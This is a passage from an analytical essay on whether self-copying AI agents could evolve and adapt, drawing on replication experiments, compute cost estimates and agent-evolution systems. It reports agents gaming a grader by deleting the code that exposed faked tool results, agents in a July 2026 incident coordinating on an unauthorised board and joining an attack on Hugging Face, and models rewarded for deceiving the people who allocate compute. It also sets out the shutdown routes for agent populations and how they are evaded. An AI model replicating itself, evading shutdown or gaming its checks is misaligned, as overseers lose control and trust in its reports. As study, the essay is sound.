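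The largest delay comes when the machines are full, because a new copy can then start only when an old one stops. If agents run for 30 days on average and are equally likely to stop on any day, the average generation time is also 30 days, even if copying takes a minute. One agent whose descendants double every hour fills a thousand machines in ten hours. Generations would be shorter if agents could push others off their machines.

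The following table puts these delays together. The longer times are rough estimates, because no one has observed a self-sustaining population of copying agents.

| Kind of copying | Fastest plausible generation | Likely average | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, hosted model | minutes | hours to weeks | money, idle agents, few willing recipients |
| Weights moved to another machine | 30–60 minutes | hours to weeks | failed attempts, too few suitable machines |
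| Model retrained each generation | hours | days to months | processors, amount of training |
| Release replaced by its successor | about 3 months | 3–6 months | the company's schedule |

### How many copies could run at once?

For agents that carry their own weights, memory is the first limit. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. An A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold one set of weights, with 26 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. Air and colleagues put the price of renting this processor at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and a million would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year. To keep running, each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day or use a machine somebody else pays for.

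Several agents can share one set of weights, because a processor can handle their requests together. If ten agents shared an A100, each would cost 10 to 20 cents an hour. But each would get less processor time, and all ten would stop if the machine did.

However much money agents had, the supply of processors would limit how many copies they could run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 had the power of about 1.7 million H100s, which are faster processors than A100s. With one copy of Qwen3.6-27B per H100, OpenAI could have run about 1.7 million copies if it had run nothing else. Agents that obtained one-thousandth of that capacity could run about 1,700 copies. Few servers on the public internet have suitable processors, though Air and colleagues expect that to change as models shrink. They also think the smaller Qwen models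 could run on the best processors sold for home computers.

There can be far more hosted agents, because each needs only a cheap server and access to the provider's model. Moltbook had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. IDC, a market research company, projects that more than a billion AI agents will be in active use worldwide by 2029, but its forecast is meant for technology companies planning capacity and covers ordinary business tools that do not copy themselves.

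A more precise count comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had started these agents, so they were not a self-copying population either. But the incident shows that more than a thousand agents can be active together without their operator intending it. More than 50 had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, so they could have shared useful changes quickly. One agent handed its research notes to a newer agent with the same task, which resembles inheritance, although the first agent had not created the second.

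### From head count to effective population size

Suppose a company gives a million customers the same assistant. Every account uses the same weights and instructions, and when the company changes either, it changes them for everyone. No account creates another, and nothing that one account learns reaches the rest. Only the company's version of the assistant can then leave successors, so the million accounts are more like the cells of one body than like competing organisms. Selection acts on a population of two if the company tries two versions and keeps the better one.

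This would change if customers could duplicate their own agents, including the notes, and duplicated some much more than others. Copies would then inherit the differences between accounts, and each account could count separately. The agents in the July incident were somewhere in between. They kept separate records and pursued different plans, but Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model. Nearly all of them would have shared any weakness in that model's weights.

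Agents that copy themselves independently may still leave very unequal numbers of successors. In a population of constant size, the effective population size is roughly the number of agents divided by the variance in their number of successors. If one agent in a hundred leaves a hundred successors and the others leave none, the variance is 99. Chance then affects a million agents about as much as it would affect 10,000 in the idealised population.

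Shutdowns reduce the effective size further. The effective size over several generations is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, which depends mostly on the smallest. If 10,000 agents copy themselves for nine generations and a shutdown leaves only ten in the next, the effective size over the ten generations is about 99. A useful variant carried by 50 of the 10,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being among ten random survivors. Half-finished adaptations would be even more likely to be lost, since lineages that carry a first change that isn't useful by itself are usually rare.

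Agents are especially exposed to this because so many can depend on the same service. In the July incident, a large share of the agents in two groups stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, although the groups had started at different times. METR does not know why. *Personality self-replicators* lists several ways to stop a population of hosted agents: the hosting company can shut down the servers, the model provider can block the requests, banks can cut off the money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agents' software. A provider could also add a warning like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, which would protect every agent on its model at once. Agents that can switch to another provider, or run an open-weight model, would be harder to stop.

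If a shutdown misses a few agents, their numbers may recover. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malware. Police forces from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. The agents that survive a shutdown may not be a random sample. In the earlier example, the cloud company closes only the accounts that send too many requests, so agents that send fewer survive.

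## Can language models evolve through copying errors?

Copying files almost never creates the differences that selection acts on, but a language model that writes out its own description from memory makes mistakes that its offspring can inherit. Hintze built models that reproduce this way and compared them with models that copy and alter their weights and with models that teach their offspring.

### A text that trains the next model

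The first of these models has memorised a program of 1,791 characters, which it recites in response to the prompt "Let there be life!". The recited program runs in a controlled environment that Hintze calls the box. It sets up a new network, the offspring, with random weights and trains it to recite the same program after the same prompt. Hintze calls the program's text the genome because it serves both as instructions for building the offspring and as the material the offspring learns.

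The mutations come from the recital. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible character, and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. A well-trained network puts nearly all the probability on the right character, but over 1,791 characters the box will sometimes draw a wrong one. The next network then trains on the text with the error in it. The program cannot avoid these errors by copying its parent's weight file, because the box gives it no access to that file.

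Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and had each model recite the genome 20 times. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 copies were exact, so about three in ten carried a mutation, compared with about one in five in the main Avida experiment. All of these mutations were fatal. For example, one offspring program saved its network under a misspelt file name, so the box could not find it.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestor, just as people wrote the first programs in Avida and Tierra, so the ancestor did not evolve either. When Hintze asked other models to write such a program, five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized models with downloadable weights succeeded, but none of 18 smaller ones did.

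Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues study a different kind of replicator in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, a text that causes any model receiving it to reply with a similar text. Only the text multiplies, whereas each copy of the genome discussed here builds a new model.

### From 5.5 to 92 per cent exact copies

Mutations in program code are too destructive for gradual improvement, so Hintze gave a second ancestor 48 lines of simple arithmetic that control the training. These lines set the size of the network, how long it trains and how much it changes at each step. The program skips any line it cannot read, so an error in one of them alters the offspring slightly without breaking it. Hintze deliberately chose poor starting values. The network had only about 27,000 parameters and learned slowly, and only 5.5 per cent of its copies were exact.

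A population of 100 such models then competed for computing power. Each received the same amount, using part of it to train itself and the rest to produce offspring. The ancestor had enough to produce 24. The next generation was 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring, so models tended to leave more descendants if they took little computing power to train and their copies worked. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of copies were exact, and the average number of exact copies per model had risen from about 1 to 20.

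Two mutations, which arose in generations 2 and 3, account for the change. Each deleted a line break, merging two lines into one that the program could not read. The first made the network slightly larger and let it train for longer. Its carrier produced 12 exact copies out of 21, compared with 2 out of 24 for the ancestor. The second more than doubled the size of the learning steps, and its carrier produced 21 exact copies out of 25. All 88 models that could still reproduce at the end had inherited both mutations.

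These mutations spread so fast because their advantages were very large. A mutation that gives its carrier six times as many exact copies has a selection coefficient of about 5, compared with 0.1 for the retry instruction in the earlier example. Gains this large were possible only because Hintze had made the ancestor so bad at copying. The population also nearly died out, since only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce in generations 1 to 3. Hintze reports a single population under these rules, so we don't know how often such mutations would arise before the population died out.

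The adaptation also lowered the mutation rate. If errors occur independently, a rise from 5.5 to 92 per cent exact copies means that the average number of errors per copy fell about 35-fold. This removed most of the variation that had allowed the population to improve.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents only by how quickly they could copy themselves. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population went extinct one generation later.

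No other group appears to have repeated these experiments, which date from November 2026, but an earlier experiment produced a similar result. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, trained small networks to output the code that trains them. Each program made two offspring with randomly altered settings, and at most 16 could run at once. Over 500 programs, the average time to make a copy fell from 175 to 41 seconds, largely because the programs evolved larger learning steps, as Hintze's did. In Schmidgall's system, though, the mutations came from a built-in routine, not from the network's own errors. The ancestors in both experiments could already copy themselves, so the results show improvement in an existing ability.

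### A new ability in an hour and a quarter

Hintze also tested whether a lineage could evolve an ability unrelated to copying. In a simple game, blocks fall towards a catcher that must catch narrow blocks and avoid wide ones. The catcher has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so it often needs a memory of the sensor readings from a moment earlier to tell the two apart. A line of 64 letters in the genome controls the catcher. Each letter gives the next move and what to remember for one combination of sensor readings and two bits of memory.

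A random controller handles about 47 per cent of the 80 test drops correctly. The best controller that does not use memory handles 77.5 per cent correctly, and one with memory can handle them all correctly.

This time a program selected the parents, as a breeder would. At each step, a model recited its genome 20 times, the program scored the resulting controllers, and the best-scoring offspring that could itself reproduce became the next parent. The ancestor scored 47.5 per cent. The lineage reached 80 per cent at step 8, a score that is impossible without memory, and a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. By then the search had tried about 2,100 of roughly 10⁶⁹ possible controllers.

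Using memory was a new adaptation, but it was easy to reach because each extra drop a model handled correctly improved its chances, much as each step helped phage lambda.

The lineage also depended on a mutator that Hintze had built into the ancestor. A network that memorises its whole genome well almost never changes the controller, while one that memorises it badly breaks its own code. The ancestor avoided both problems by training each offspring on eight versions of the genome that differed only in the controller, where about one letter in 16 had been replaced at random. The offspring memorised the code but spread some probability over alternative letters in the controller. On average, about four of the controller's 64 letters changed in each copy, and 16 of every 20 copies had no changes elsewhere.

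The network contributed little to the search. Hintze ran the same procedure on the 64 letters alone, with an ordinary program making the mutations, and 30 lineages improved about as fast. The network also did not play the game, since the box read the controller directly from the text. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can carry and pass on an evolving set of instructions, but it gives no reason to think that a model's recital errors are better than other random errors.

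Parts of the genome decayed when selection did not act on them. At step 97 the mutator damaged itself and could no longer write three of the 12 letters. A separate lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps it answered only 84 of the questions correctly, and no beneficial mutation had appeared. A third lineage cut the computation needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing the component that relates each character to earlier ones, which a network does not need if it only has to recite one fixed text. Hintze followed each of these lineages only once, so the number of steps could be quite different in a repeat.

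### Altering copied weights

Training every offspring network from scratch takes a lot of computation, which a model can avoid by passing on its weights. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network to output its own weights, though it copied itself less well when it also had to classify images.

In Hintze's version, the network output a program that loaded the parent's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. The offspring inherited the altered weights but not errors in the program's text, which affected only how well that one program worked. The output also contained a controller for the block-catching game, and each additional drop handled correctly raised a model's expected number of offspring by 20 per cent. Each network had 10,761 weights. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

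| Chance of change per weight | Changed weights per copy | Average accuracy at the end | Best population | Models still able to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% | most populations extinct |
| 0.00003 | 0.3 | 59% | 73% | 26% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| 0.000003 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | 75% |

All the populations started at 50 per cent accuracy, and the best ones made most of their progress early. Even the best population's average accuracy stayed just below 77.5 per cent, the most a controller can reach without memory. A population that lasted 5,000 generations made 500,000 copies, over 200 times as many as the lineage that found the perfect controller.

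The failure happened mainly because random changes to the weights affected the copying code and the controller together. The code took up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the code. In populations of only 100, this damage built up faster than selection removed it. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them within about 1,300 generations. Lower rates slowed the decay but also made useful changes to the controller rarer.

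Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation caused the network to insert the characters "#0" into the line of the program that alters the weights. The computer treats everything after the "#" as a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. Models with this change had no damaged offspring, and their descendants took over. Selection also lowered mutation rates in Avida, but these populations stopped mutating completely and could no longer adapt. When Hintze prevented this by not letting any model identical to its parent reproduce, all 80 populations in a further test died out.

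An agent that copies its weight file in the ordinary way is already in the state these twelve populations reached. Its weights could evolve through random changes only if something kept introducing those changes, and selection would favour agents that disabled that source.

### Larger models tolerate more

Hintze's networks were unusually fragile because they had to reproduce a program character by character. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to the weights of ordinary pretrained models and tested 500 altered versions of each on school arithmetic problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, none of the altered versions did as well as the original. At 32 billion, 64 per cent did as well or better. A large model could therefore keep working after random changes that would ruin a tiny one, and some of those changes would improve its performance on particular tasks.

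It is less clear that these changes would help a copying agent. An agent needs many skills to copy itself, and Gan and Isola found that the changes that most improved one task tended to harm others. Their largest gains also came from letting the 50 best versions vote on each answer, while an agent that copies itself passes on only one version. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They made many variants of a model by adding a fixed random preference for some words over others to its output, then let the best variants vote. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63 to 81 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when they altered the weights of the same number of variants.

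Random changes also seem to bring out abilities that a model already has. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) matched the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning (further training for one task) by adding the same small adjustment to a model's internal state for every input. They conclude that the model already had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

Gröger and colleagues then looked for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, among randomly altered versions of 18 models. They found a behaviour more often when a wide range of internal adjustments could produce it, and they did not find the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges in any model. Bringing out a dormant ability could still count as a new adaptation, but these results suggest that random changes to the weights would mostly find the abilities that are easiest to bring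 out.

### Teaching an offspring what its parent knows

The genomes in the first experiments contained all the information in their models. A useful language model contains far more information than it could write out, so its offspring would have to be trained on samples of its output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, with 0.6 billion parameters.

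The parent generated a large body of text, and the offspring, a new network with random weights, learned to match the probabilities that the parent assigned to each next word. The offspring also trained at intervals on the genome, now a 14,258-character program that carries out the sampling and training. Hintze took offspring from different stages of a single training run, up to 2 billion tokens of text.

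The genome survived much better than the knowledge did. After 2 billion tokens, 11 of 16 copies of the genome were exact and two others still worked. The offspring did far worse than its parent on everything else:

| Test | Parent | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming tasks, attempts passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

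Across seven standard tests, the offspring kept 36 per cent of its parent's advantage over guessing. It retained about half of the facts its parent was most confident about and a quarter of the others.

Making this one offspring took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a top consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that using five times as much text would take 10 to 16 days and preserve about two-thirds of what the parent knows. Making 100 such offspring would take one consumer card four and a half years. Using many processors in parallel would shorten that, but a single generation would still take more than a week.

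More training might not close the gap. One curve fitted to the results levels off at 41 per cent of the parent's advantage, though a straight line, which would keep rising, fits as well. Later generations would probably lose more. Hintze trained one grandchild, on only 100 million tokens, and it had no working offspring. The first-generation offspring trained on that amount had none either. Nobody has yet followed such a lineage for several generations.

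Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, followed lineages in which each model trained on text written by the one before. In one experiment, every generation started from the same pretrained model with 125 million parameters. After ten generations, the training text contained 59 per cent of its original rare words. When people had written 30 per cent of the text in each generation, the text kept 81 per cent of those words. In simpler models that only count word sequences, the losses were almost exactly what chance would cause. A sample can miss a rare word by chance, just as a rare gene variant can fail to reach the next generation, and the word does not come back without an outside source.

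Teaching is therefore a poor basis for rapid adaptation. Each generation takes days, and a useful mutation would have to make up for the knowledge its carrier had lost. Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write the genome itself. The smallest model that wrote a working one has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many, and teaching its offspring would take far more compute.

### Fine-tuning copied weights

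Hintze describes another possibility but did not test it. A model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of text, which it also passes on with changes. The offspring would start with everything its parent had learned, and the changes in the text would supply the variation. Each copy would require one round of fine-tuning, which could take hours or days, depending on the amount of text and the number of processors.

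Other researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that write their own fine-tuning data. Hintze knows of no system in which models inherit, vary and compete through a body of text. In Hintze's view, such a system would undergo Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, but selection could still act on the differences between models.

Such a lineage might also stop changing, because a model that skips the fine-tuning needs less compute to copy itself and cannot damage its offspring. Whether selection would favor exact copying depends on how fast the environment changes. Le trained lineages on 2,000 invented facts and found that models that inherited their weights kept more knowledge when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. If providers often fixed the flaws that agents used to copy themselves, exact copies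 would soon rely on methods that no longer worked, and lineages that kept learning could overtake them.

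## How much faster is evolution when a language model writes the variations?

Copying errors rarely improve a program. But an agent or its owner can have a language model rewrite the prompt or code before each copy. This is directed variation, because the model has learned how prompts and programs usually work.

A larger share of mutations should be useful when a language model writes them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) uses a system of this kind and contrasts its edits, which follow the rules of the programming language and build on the parent program's logic, with random changes to single characters. If one rewrite in 20 helps, a population of 20 agents produces on average one beneficial mutant per generation. The earlier example needed a thousand agents to do the same, because only one copy in a thousand carried a useful change.

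A single rewrite can also change several parts at once. In the earlier example, 100,000 agents with one-in-a-million mutations took about 32,000 generations to acquire the two changes needed to move to a new type of server. A model rewriting agents to work on the new server would normally make both changes together. If it did so in only one copy in 10,000, and the pair still gave a 10 per cent advantage, the expected wait would be about one generation.

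How well a model can direct its edits depends on the information it has about the goal. Its input may contain only the parent's text, or it may also include a record of the parent's failures and the scores of earlier versions.

### Twenty agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) told the rewriting model nothing about the goal. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token of output cost one unit.

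Agents started with 1,000 units, and the experiment removed any whose balance fell below zero. To fill each gap, it picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt. The instruction asked for variation and did not mention payment or success. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not learn or plan. In a third condition, nobody earned or paid anything, and the experiment replaced two agents per round with rewritten copies of others, all chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

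| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Replacements per agent over a run | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.9 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Output costs money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 2.5 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2.5 | 6.7 of 20 |

The fourth column is calculated from the replacement rates. The first market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 18 over 25 rounds, slightly fewer than the 20 places in the population. The second replaced 1.99 per round, or about 50 in total. Accuracy in the first market more than doubled in less than one turnover of the population, whereas a sweep at s = 0.1 takes around a hundred generations.

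Much of this speed came from the harsh rules. An agent that always answered wrongly went bankrupt in the third round, and an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. New agents also descended only from the top five. Few real markets would remove poor performers so quickly.

The rewriter may have contributed too. Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that Claude, when asked for variation, tends to write longer prompts that make agents show more of their working. This tendency cannot explain the whole gain in the first market, where final accuracy was 94 per cent, significantly higher than the 67 per cent reached without selection. It probably contributed less than 29 points there, because the population without selection went through almost three times as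 many rewrites. If the effect is proportional to the number of rewrites, it accounts for about 11 of the 57 points gained in the first market.

The second market gives a cleaner comparison because it had the same turnover as the condition without selection. Selection brought accuracy down to 10 per cent there, even though it was working against the rewriter's bias. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so selection had not finished.

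Some of the change must have come from selection among the 20 founding prompts, which already differed because Claude had written each as a variation on one original. In eight of the ten runs where output cost money, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. The accuracy market had so few replacements that the inaccurate founders may simply have gone bankrupt while the accurate ones survived. The averages do not show how much of the rise came from this selection and how much from later rewrites.

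The agents also used an ability Claude already had. Claude multiplies large numbers much more reliably when it writes out the steps. Successful prompts in the first market included the instruction to "work through each problem step by step", while one in the second market included "silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, token use correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.82). The original prompt already produced some correct answers, so the rise in accuracy was an improvement and not a novel adaptation.

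All 1,751 rewritten prompts worked, in that every agent submitted an answer in every round, whereas every error in Hintze's first lineage was fatal. Accuracy collapsed in a market that neither rewarded nor punished it, because cheap answers were too short to include working. Selection on one trait can therefore quickly change another that nobody is monitoring. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of problem, and they chose the rewriting instruction and population size after a pilot, so other set-ups could evolve more slowly.

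### Evolving programs towards a score

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system used in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gives the language models that rewrite its programs a goal. A person supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The language models then rewrite the better programs, and the system keeps the best results as parents for the next round. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), mathematicians used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming a forbidden pattern.

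Unlike the problem-solving programs in AlphaEvolve, the agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edit their own code. The system started with one simple coding agent and created 80 more. For each new agent, it chose a parent, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. OpenAI's o1 model read a record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement, which the parent then made to its own code. The record included official tests that the agents could not see while working, but the researchers found no sign that any agent had memorised the answers. Each new agent then attempted 10 programming problems, and up to 190 more if it did well.

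The best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. It had acquired a tool for replacing a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and it made several attempts at each problem and picked the best. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or about $275 for each new agent, with one produced every four hours.

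Even with this guidance, only 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. When the original agent made all the edits, the share was 33 per cent, and the best score reached only 39 per cent. Agents that had become better programmers therefore made better edits, so the supply of useful mutations grew during the run, which did not happen with the microbes and digital organisms in the earlier experiments.

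*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a successor in which the model proposes edits after comparing agents. It used a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and needed fewer new agents:

| System and test | New agents | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 | 20% to 50% | about 2 weeks |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 24 | 68% to 78% | 96 hours |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 24 | 51% to 93% | 40 hours |

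Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The gain on SWE-bench was only six more problems out of 60. With a newer model, the Mendel system's first agent already scored higher than the best one the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved. The two systems used different selections of problems, but it seems a better model can help more than two weeks of evolving the code around an old one.

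Some of the evolved code also suited only one model. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved an agent on Polyglot using o3-mini, and the agent's code raised that model's score from 14 to 31 per cent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same code raised the score only from 32 to 33 per cent.

If better agents make better edits, improvement could accelerate. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. This made little difference on Polyglot, where the median score over five runs rose from 14 to 34 per cent after 80 new agents, compared with 38 per cent for the original system. The researchers then took procedures that had evolved while the agents learned to review papers and train simulated robots, and used them to build an agent that grades mathematics solutions. The score rose from zero to 63 per cent in 50 rounds, while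 the original procedure made no progress.

This is a large effect, but the first grader scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. When the original agent could also rewrite its own procedure, it reached 61 per cent after 200 rounds, compared with 64 per cent for agents that started with the evolved procedure. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evolved procedure therefore gave a head start on a new task, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not show improvement that keeps accelerating.

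### Why fitness need not rise

A skilled designer will not necessarily produce better successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which each program designs its own successors and people decide how much computing power those successors receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Biological models usually assume small, reversible mutations, but in this model a successor may have little in common with its parent. The possible programs form a tree that branches forever, so no lineage ever returns to an earlier design.

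Fitness can fall in this model. If every program designs exactly one kind of successor, and each successor is slightly worse than the last, selection has no alternatives to choose from and the population gets steadily worse. More generally, a program's long-term success depends on the average fitness of its descendants over many generations, which Harris calls its *lineage exponent*, and not on its own fitness. A very fit program with poor successors therefore loses to a mediocre one with good successors. Another coding system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a similar idea. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

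Harris proves that average fitness does approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. For example, suppose a program with fitness 2 makes locked copies 10 per cent of the time and otherwise designs successors that, like all their descendants, have fitness 1. Average fitness drops from 2 to 1.1 in the next generation. But the locked copies double each generation while the others only replace themselves, so after eight generations the locked copies make up 93 per cent of the population. Without them, average fitness would stay at 1.

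The theorem does not establish how long this takes. It also implies that the locked copies, which no longer design anything new, eventually make up almost the whole population. Digital organisms and Hintze's models similarly evolved towards fewer mutations. In a small population, the last programs that still produced new designs could disappear by chance before they produced a better one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids both problems with an archive. It keeps every agent that can still edit code, and any of them that scores below 100 per cent can become a parent later. Two ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a stricter system might have abandoned that lineage. When the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, the best score was 23 per cent instead of 50. Always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent gave 40 per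 cent. Agents copying themselves outside a laboratory would have no archive unless they or somebody else kept old versions and restarted them.

### Borrowing between lineages

Agents can easily reuse code from other lineages, but Harris's model leaves this out. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text that changes what an agent knows, such as prompts and memories, from code that changes what it can do, such as tools. Agents can share both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) goes further and treats a group of agents that share their experience as the thing that improves.

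Borrowing reduces the waste of clonal interference, as the exchange of DNA did in Cooper's bacteria. When a borrowed tool does not fit an agent's other code, a language model can rewrite either one, whereas a bacterium receives a piece of DNA as it is.

The records from the hyperagent experiments include an example of such a combination, which took very little time to choose but was harder to make work. One agent compared two earlier versions that reviewed papers. Version 55 was more accurate, at 63 per cent, but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was more balanced and scored 61 per cent. In its notes, the agent proposed combining version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance. Twenty minutes later, a new entry recorded that version 66 had scored only 52 per cent and accepted nearly everything, because an earlier change had overcorrected.

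If every agent borrows the same popular tool, the population also becomes more uniform, and all its members share the tool's flaws. AlphaEvolve can limit this uniformity by dividing programs into separate "islands", as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, or by keeping programs of different lengths and complexity. Agents that download tools from one public library would have neither safeguard.

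### Repeated ideas and short lineages

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often model-written changes help. It covers 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematics and programming problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds and produced about 88 different programs. The final best program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so roughly one program in 15 to 22 belonged to the winning lineage.

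This is only a rough guide to the beneficial mutation rate, because some edits in the winning lineage may not have helped and some useful edits were in lineages that lost. But a rate of around one in 20 would be about 5,000 times the one in 100,000 assumed in the earlier calculations for large populations. That difference would explain why these systems improve with dozens of candidates while digital organisms need millions. The ratio is not a measured speed-up, because no experiment here compares random and model-written changes on the same task.

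The advantage also fades during a run. Half of the programming runs had found their best program by about the halfway point, and half of the mathematics runs by about three-quarters of the way through. About 30 per cent of the lines that models added were identical to lines already deleted from the same lineage, typically about five rounds earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A model that sees only the current program has no record of earlier deletions, so it can add the same lines again.

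The most common edits adjusted numbers in an existing program, but changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through the mathematics runs and tuned their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 tests for each. In 13 cases, the result was at least as good as the best program from the full run, so much of the later evolution was doing work that a standard method could do with fewer tests.

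Breakthroughs also involved luck. The researchers returned to 36 points where a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same input ten times. It almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the breakthrough program's score, and Pelleriti and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are broadly reproducible. But the parent program may already have scored that much. In one case, replays that produced something like the parent still reached 96 per cent. Larger populations would therefore probably help, because they would try more rewrites of each promising program.

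### When the score can be gamed

Directed variation can also raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted agents to stop inventing the results of tools they had not used. The scoring program checked for markers that the agent's code added to its records whenever it used a tool. A marker in the model's own writing meant that the model had faked the result. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

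A program can also fit the test too closely without any such trick. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored their competitive programming programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted. On one problem, a system's public score improved while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

Programs can game human judges as well. Harris shows that if a program's fitness increases with both its real ability and, independently, its success at deceiving the people who allocate computing power, a population that reaches maximum fitness will have maximised both. Objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, but not the reward for exploiting flaws in the tests.

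For agents that copy themselves without supervision, selection depends on the number of working copies, which is hard to fake. But an agent that edits itself still needs a way to judge which edits to keep. If it relies on a script that reports whether copying succeeded, it may keep an edit that changes only the report. Selection would not favour that edit, because it would produce no extra copies, but the agent would have wasted a generation on it.

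## How many days or years would a new adaptation take?

The simplest way to estimate from microbes how long copying agents would take to adapt is to multiply the number of generations the microbes needed by an agent's generation time. The Decoder gives an average of 50 minutes per successful copy in Palisade's tests. Lenski's bacteria became about 26 per cent fitter in their first 2,000 generations, which would take agents 69 days at that rate. One population began to eat citrate after about 31,500 generations, which would take agents about three years.

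Real generations would probably take longer than 50 minutes, because that figure leaves out failed attempts and idle time. The conversion also ignores how many copies a population makes in each generation, which is a more serious fault because every copy is another chance for a useful mutation.

### Counting copies as well as generations

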